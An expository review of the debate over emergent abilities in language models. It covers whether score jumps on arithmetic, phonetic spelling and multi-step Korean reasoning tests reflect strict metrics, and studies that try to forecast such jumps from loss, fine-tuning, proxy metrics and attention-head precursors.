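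But some of these scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, give partial credit only if the answer has more than one word. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, so 524 has no words in common with the correct answer 534, and these scores are about as strict as exact match. Berti and colleagues list arithmetic, the periodic table and phonetic spelling among the tasks where performance jumps even with partial credit. The name of a chemical element is usually one word too. Berti and colleagues also report that the BIG-Bench team found the jumps on arithmetic and the periodic table disappeared under smoother scores. A jump that remains under one partial-credit score can therefore disappear under another.

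The appendix also uses BLEU in two incompatible ways. In the analysis of the loss, BLEU is one of the scores that stay near chance and hide progress, but in the comparison of scores, it is supposed to reveal such progress by giving partial credit. If BLEU can hide improvement, a jump in BLEU does not rule out the scoring explanation.

Schaeffer and colleagues made this case in the published version of their paper. They showed that BLEU gives "hello there general" a score of zero even against an identical reference text, because three words contain no four-word sequence. In their simulations, BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5 to 10 percent.

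### The case of phonetic spelling

Converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling is the most informative of these tasks, because its answers can contain many words. The model might be given "ðə kæt sæt ɒn ðə mæt" and have to write "the cat sat on the mat". According to Wei's list, GPT-3 became able to do this at 175 billion parameters. LaMDA's BLEU score stayed close to zero up to about 27 billion parameters and then rose.

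Strict scoring can explain much of the flat stretch. The p^2.5 approximation for BLEU gives these scores:

| Words right, % | Approximate BLEU |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.18 |
| 70 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 0.77 |

A model could go from getting no words right to getting one in five right, and its BLEU score would still look like zero on most charts.

However, this doesn't explain the bend in the loss. Wei accepts that LaMDA's progress on arithmetic looks slightly smoother when measured by loss, but says the loss on phonetic spelling has a "large kink" that would have been hard to predict. Since the loss does not require whole words to be right, the kink suggests the larger models really started to improve faster.

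The smooth part of the loss curve is harder to interpret. To measure loss, a tester gives the model part of the correct answer and checks how probable the model considers the next correct token. After "the cat sat on the", a model can give "mat" a high probability without using the phonetic symbols. Small models may therefore have lowered their loss by getting better at English rather than at transliteration. If so, the kink could mark the size at which models began to use the symbols, and the flat BLEU curve would reflect the small models' transliteration ability more accurately than their falling loss.

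Researchers could check this by measuring how much including the phonetic text in the prompt lowers a model's loss on the same answers. If this reduction grew steadily from the smallest models upwards, the scoring would explain most of the jump. If it stayed near zero until the kink, the ability itself would have appeared late.

Other evidence for real jumps is stronger because it doesn't depend on BLEU. When researchers mixed invented biographies into web text, the loss on the biographies fell suddenly at a certain model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that runs with different seeds still split into two groups under a continuous score. Barez and colleagues, reviewing the dispute in November 2026, conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. They note that researchers have also seen sharp changes in the losses on single examples and in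 models' internal representations.

Strict scoring does not always produce a jump. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of two collections of models from a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. The twelve benchmarks included MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems marked on the final answer. None showed a sharp transition, although some curves rose and fell. But the study pooled models with very different designs and training. If each family jumps at a different size, the combined curve will be gradual even if each family's curve is steep.

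### A Korean test with every step marked

Testers can give partial credit on problems with several steps by marking each step. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) does this with 100 questions that combine simple reasoning with knowledge of Korean culture, half about dates and half about zodiac signs.

In one date question, someone remarks on Korea's National Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was two days earlier. The model must give the lunar calendar date for three days after that birthday. It has to identify the year and the date of the holiday (3 October), subtract two days to find the birthday (1 October), add three days and convert the result (4 October) to the lunar calendar. The zodiac questions take up to seven steps. GPT-4o compared each answer with a worked solution and identified the first step that went wrong.

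Son and colleagues plotted the average scores of 19 models against training compute and report that scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, then rose sharply. That threshold does not fit their own method of estimating compute, which multiplies parameters by training tokens and then by six. Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, comes out at about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the threshold, yet it averaged 8 percent. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average stayed at 0 up to 7 billion parameters, then rose fairly modestly, to 8 percent at 14 and 32 billion and 12 percent at 72 billion.

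To see where the jump came from, Son and colleagues set aside the five best models and fitted a straight line to the others' results at each step. The lines predicted the best models' performance on every intermediate step, but not on the last one. The final step of a zodiac question is only a simple division, so Son and colleagues doubt that it requires a new ability. They suggest that errors accumulating over the steps cause the jump, and that dividing the problems into smaller steps would make the trends linear.

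Their step-by-step results don't support this reading. Errors also accumulate before the second-to-last step, and the lines still worked there. The table shows how often some of the models were right up to the last step, how often they were right at the end, and, calculated from those two figures, the share of attempts that passed the last step after getting that far.

| Model | Zodiac: right before last step, % | Zodiac: right at the end, % | Passed last step, % | Dates: right before last step, % | Dates: right at the end, % | Passed last step, % |
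|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE3.5-32B | 22 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 12 | 43 | 30 | 4 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28 | 20 | 71 | 30 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 32 | 100 | 40 | 28 | 70 |
| o1-mini | 44 | 44 | 100 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 56 | 56 | 100 | 60 | 34 | 57 |

On the zodiac questions, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o reached the last step about equally often, but their final scores were 12, 20 and 32 percent. These differences therefore came from the last step, not from errors accumulated before it. GPT-4o and o1 both passed the last step every time they reached it, so o1 did better than GPT-4o because it lost fewer attempts to earlier errors.

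The last steps may also be harder than they look. On the date questions, the model has to convert a date to the lunar calendar, for which there is no simple rule. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, passed the final step of every zodiac question it reached but failed every lunar conversion, possibly because the conversion depends on remembered facts that small models lack. Alternatively, GPT-4o, the judge, may have marked the last step wrong whenever the answer was wrong and it found no earlier mistake.

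The test has too few questions to settle the matter. Each half has 50, so Qwen2.5-7B reached the final zodiac step only five times. A model with a 43 percent chance of passing that step would fail all five attempts about 6 percent of the time.

### Is an exact answer the right standard?

Even when a milder score removes a jump, researchers disagree about what this means. Wei argues that the strict score is often what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei also thinks benchmarks should measure what people want from a model, because benchmarks guide research.

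Quanta Magazine presents the opposite view with a similar example. For 100 + 278, 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34, and a test that scores them the same misses that difference. That is true, but edit distance does not measure this kind of closeness, because it compares digits rather than the sizes of the numbers.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to use a model for bookkeeping needs to know how often its sums are exactly right, while a researcher studying how the model came to do sums needs a score that also gives credit for partial success. These needs are closer in translation, because a translation with one wrong word can still be useful. A jump in translation is therefore better evidence of a sudden gain in ability than a jump in arithmetic. Berti and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt's report of such a jump in translation from French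 to English, though the score was again BLEU.

Boaz Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, agrees that many jumps disappear under a different score but thinks some still matter, because real tasks often require many things to go right at once. He also gives an example in which changing the score would not have removed the jump. He and several colleagues trained networks to tell whether the sum of certain bits was odd or even. Both the error rate and the loss, which is a continuous score, dropped abruptly, even though the networks' weights on the relevant bits had been changing more gradually.

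Wei also concedes that some reported jumps may be noise and that some tasks improve smoothly under other scores. A smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict when the strict score will rise, but in 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Wei points as well to tasks on which performance first falls as models grow, then suddenly improves a lot. Strict scoring alone can't explain this pattern, because under the pᴸ rule exact match rises whenever accuracy per token does, so a steadily improving model would never show a dip.

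Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious between the two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they described the choice of score as "likely wholly responsible" for the jumps, but in the published version they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that others might be real. They also acknowledged that the best score depends on what people want from an answer. They knew of no study that had measured whether people see an answer as worthless until it is nearly right.

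## Can a jump be predicted from smaller models?

If strict scoring is the whole cause of a jump, the underlying ability is improving steadily, and researchers should be able to use a smoother measure on small models to predict when the strict score will rise. Forecasting therefore tests the scoring explanation, but neither outcome is conclusive. A forecast can fail because of noise or a poor choice of measure, and it can succeed even if the ability didn't grow gradually, since a model could change abruptly at a loss that researchers already know.

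### Forecasting in two steps

Forecasts of accuracy based directly on model size or compute tend to be noisy, so some researchers work in two steps. They measure something that changes smoothly with size, such as the loss on the correct answers, in several small models and extend the trend to the size they care about. They then convert the predicted loss into accuracy, using a curve fitted to models for which they know both.

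Small errors in the predicted loss can greatly change the model size at which a jump is predicted. Take again the imaginary model family whose loss per token was (N/c)^(−a), with c = 100 million and a = 0.5, and a test that requires an exact match on 20-token answers. Suppose researchers have trained models with up to 1 billion parameters, all of which score practically zero, and estimate the exponent a from their losses.

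| Estimate of a | Predicted loss per token at 10 billion parameters | Predicted exact match at 10 billion, % | Predicted size for a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.126 | 8 | 176 billion |
| 0.50 (correct) | 0.100 | 14 | 83 billion |
| 0.55 | 0.079 | 20 | 45 billion |

Misjudging the exponent by a tenth roughly doubles or halves the size at which models would get half of the answers right.

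The problem is worse when the loss falls slowly as models grow. A model has to reach a given loss to reach a given score. If the loss is proportional to size to the power −a, overestimating the loss by a factor f makes the predicted size too large by a factor of f^(1/a). A 10 percent overestimate adds 21 percent to the predicted size if a is 0.5, but more than triples it if a is 0.083, the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for ordinary text.

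In this example the formula for converting loss into accuracy is known, but in practice researchers have to fit the curve. If every model they have trained scores at chance, their data cover only the flat part, and any curve that begins flat will fit.

### Equal loss, equal score

The most widely used smooth measure is the pretraining loss, a model's loss on general text before it is trained for particular tasks. To find out how well it predicts test performance, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They gave every copy twelve tests, six in English and six in Chinese.

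The scores for the copies of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses matched. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, largely followed the same pattern.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Scores on the two exams, MMLU and C-Eval, still had this flat stretch when measured with a continuous score. The answer format can't explain it either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams are harder.

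Models of all three sizes began to improve on the tests at about the same loss, which does not fit the depth explanation well. If the tests required a minimum number of layers, a model with too few would stay at chance however low its loss fell.

Du and colleagues also convert the threshold into a model size. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that extra parameters cannot remove, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss therefore reaches a threshold η when

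N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

For example, if L∞ were 1.7 and α were 0.3, a threshold of 2.1 would require 2.1 times as many parameters as a threshold of 2.2.

This formula is more useful for explaining a known jump than for forecasting a new one. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four harder tests, so their scores did not show where the threshold was, even though their losses followed a smooth trend. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable.

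### Where multiple-choice forecasts go wrong

On multiple-choice tests, researchers can see where the link between score and scale weakens. In their 2024 study of five model families and twelve benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute. The first score they used was the log-probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score had a correlation with compute above 0.75 (1 would be perfect) for about 90 percent of the questions.

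They then rescaled the probabilities so that the available options added up to 100 percent, after which only about 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

Rescaling does this because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Larger models tend to give more probability to both correct and incorrect options, but for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over a whole test. If probability moves from a very unlikely option to the most likely wrong one, a right answer can become wrong, but moving it between two very unlikely options has no effect.

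To forecast accuracy, researchers might therefore need a separate trend for every answer option of every question. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone could extend such trends reliably. Their result also makes a failed forecast on a multiple-choice test poor evidence of a sudden change in the model, because the scoring alone can make accuracy hard to predict from compute.

The link between loss and score is often too irregular to use for prediction. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend, or jumped.

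The 39 percent describes the shapes of curves in one collection of models, not how often forecasts succeed, and jumps are only one of the five irregular patterns. The pattern also changed easily between experiments, which is more worrying. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, showed a clean trend in one set of experiments and a curve that changed direction in another, which used fewer answer options.

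The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on one web collection with models trained on another, using CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. When they measured the loss on web text, the first group improved at a higher loss than the second. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models on the same text, but developers who compare different training sets cannot do this.

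### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast a jump using only models that still scored near chance (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). They fine-tuned small models on the task and recorded the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only saw a few solved examples in a prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, the rise began at an even higher loss.

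They describe the score at pretraining loss L as

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

so it stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. The turning point depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants fitted to the experiments. Snell and colleagues extend this second curve down to the few examples in a prompt, which lets them forecast when an ordinary prompted model will improve.

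They fitted the curves to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from the OpenLLaMA family, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld the better copies to see how early the method still worked:

| Task | Compute at the jump, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
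|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, one forecast made between two successful ones missed the margin, probably because of noise.

These horizons are much shorter than the thousandfold forecasts for GPT-4, but Snell and colleagues point out that those forecasts covered only tasks where smaller models were already making progress.

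A margin of 0.1 in the loss also allows a large error in predicted model size, as Snell and colleagues' forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test, shows. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04 percent of its problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 percent. Snell and colleagues forecast that scores would begin to rise once the loss was about 0.15 lower than the largest model's. On the Llama 2 scaling curve, this meant about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the forecast against. Since lowering the loss by 0.15 takes 4.6 times as many parameters here, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of almost three.

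Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was sometimes enough to lift a small model above chance, so a shortage of layers or parameters was not the only thing holding these models back. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one.

They also scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability of the correct answer, and the flat stretch remained, so a continuous score on the same tests would not have given the warning that fine-tuning did.

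### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to each step of a correct solution when given one. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this as an early signal in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and compare the model's predictions with the solution token by token.

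Patel and colleagues combine ten measures of a model's predictions with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare ones more weight, to get 80 possible "proxy metrics". One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable, and another is how evenly the model spreads its probability. The researchers use early results to choose a metric for each task.

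They tested the forecasts on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used copies saved during its first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The table gives the errors in percentage points for five of the ten tests, and the average for all ten.

| Test | Forecast from proxy | Forecast from loss | Forecast from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
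| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy roughly halved the average error and gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests. But each error was measured on one final copy of one model, so some of the nearly perfect forecasts were probably lucky. The experiment also follows a single model through training, so it does not show that the same curves would hold from small models to large ones.

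A jump is more likely on harder tests, and for these Patel and colleagues completed only the first of the two steps. On six tests of difficult reasoning, they predicted the proxies' values at about four times the compute, with an average error of 3 percent of the range over which each proxy had varied. They did not convert these values into forecasts of accuracy.

A simpler signal is the probability a model gives to the reference answer. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters, which score near chance on GSM8K, TriviaQA (a general knowledge test) and HumanEval (a programming test). They instead measured how many bits it would take to encode each byte of the reference answer using the model's probabilities. This number kept falling as the loss on general text fell. Models trained on fresh,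 repeated or paraphrased text all lay on the same curve, which extends the finding that models with equal loss perform equally well.

A score near chance can therefore hide measurable progress, as the scoring explanation requires. But the models may only have become better at English, as with LaMDA's falling loss on phonetic spelling, because a worked solution to a school maths problem contains ordinary English as well as sums. Accuracy on these tests had also not yet risen, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the measure would have predicted when accuracy would rise.

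Qin and colleagues also forecast the loss itself, using a formula fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters. Their predictions for models 2 to 20 times larger were typically off by about 8 percent. At a loss of 2.2, that error would be about 0.18, more than the margin of 0.1 that Snell and colleagues allowed. Some of the runs repeated their training text as many as 64 times, so forecasts for more ordinary training might be better.

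### A warning sign inside the network

For copying, researchers know which part of the model has to form first. The induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the preceding token. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used this earlier head as an early sign that copying would emerge.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. They learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning sign was a first-layer head's attention to the preceding token passing a fixed level. This typically happened 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15 percent of the training that copying required. Networks that showed the sign earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A forecast window 300 steps wide contained the step at which copying appeared in all 15 runs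 that Howe had held out for testing and in 19 of 20 new runs. Half of the new runs used a wider network, and the other half used a different language.

The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, and by then the change was already under way.

The alarm gave false alarms in one artificial language, where attending to the preceding token was useful for reasons unrelated to copying. It went off in all 10 networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the network's output. The 975-step lead also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters. Halving the rate more than doubled the lead. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 percent of the way to the step at which copying appeared, so multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 gave a more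 general forecast. This rule worked in all five runs of a final test.

These results can be reconciled with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the seed affects when Pythia models learn a skill. The seed may set the timing, and the attention pattern may reveal it before the output does. In that case, nobody could predict the step before training began, but someone watching the run could narrow it down.

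However, Howe's networks all succeeded at about the same time, so there was little variation to predict. The slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, and a fixed guess of 6,500 steps would never have been wrong by more than 900 steps. The Pythia runs varied more widely, and some of the smaller models never learned to continue the number sequence. An alarm that works on Howe's networks might do worse on the Pythia runs.

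The two studies also measured copying differently. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could complete one particular example, while Howe used random sequences. In all five public Pythia models that Howe tested, copying of random sequences appeared between the same two saved versions, at 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. The general ability to copy may therefore appear at a fairly consistent point in training, while its use in a particular prompt may depend more on chance.

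Howe acknowledges that most abilities have no known precursor. And the alarm predicts when during training one network will learn to copy, not how large a model has to be to learn it.

### If the loss falls faster

If some abilities appear at a fixed loss, when they appear depends on how quickly developers lower the loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed how the loss of the company's models had fallen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 of these models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

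A threshold 0.1 below the current loss would have been four and a half years away at the earlier rate, but would be about eight months away at the new one. Abilities tied to different thresholds would arrive closer together, so researchers would have less time to study one before the next appeared. This is only an illustration, because the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found does not apply to a different set of text.

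The faster pace may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was then catching up.

Pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. An ability that comes from reinforcement learning could therefore appear without the pretraining loss crossing any threshold.
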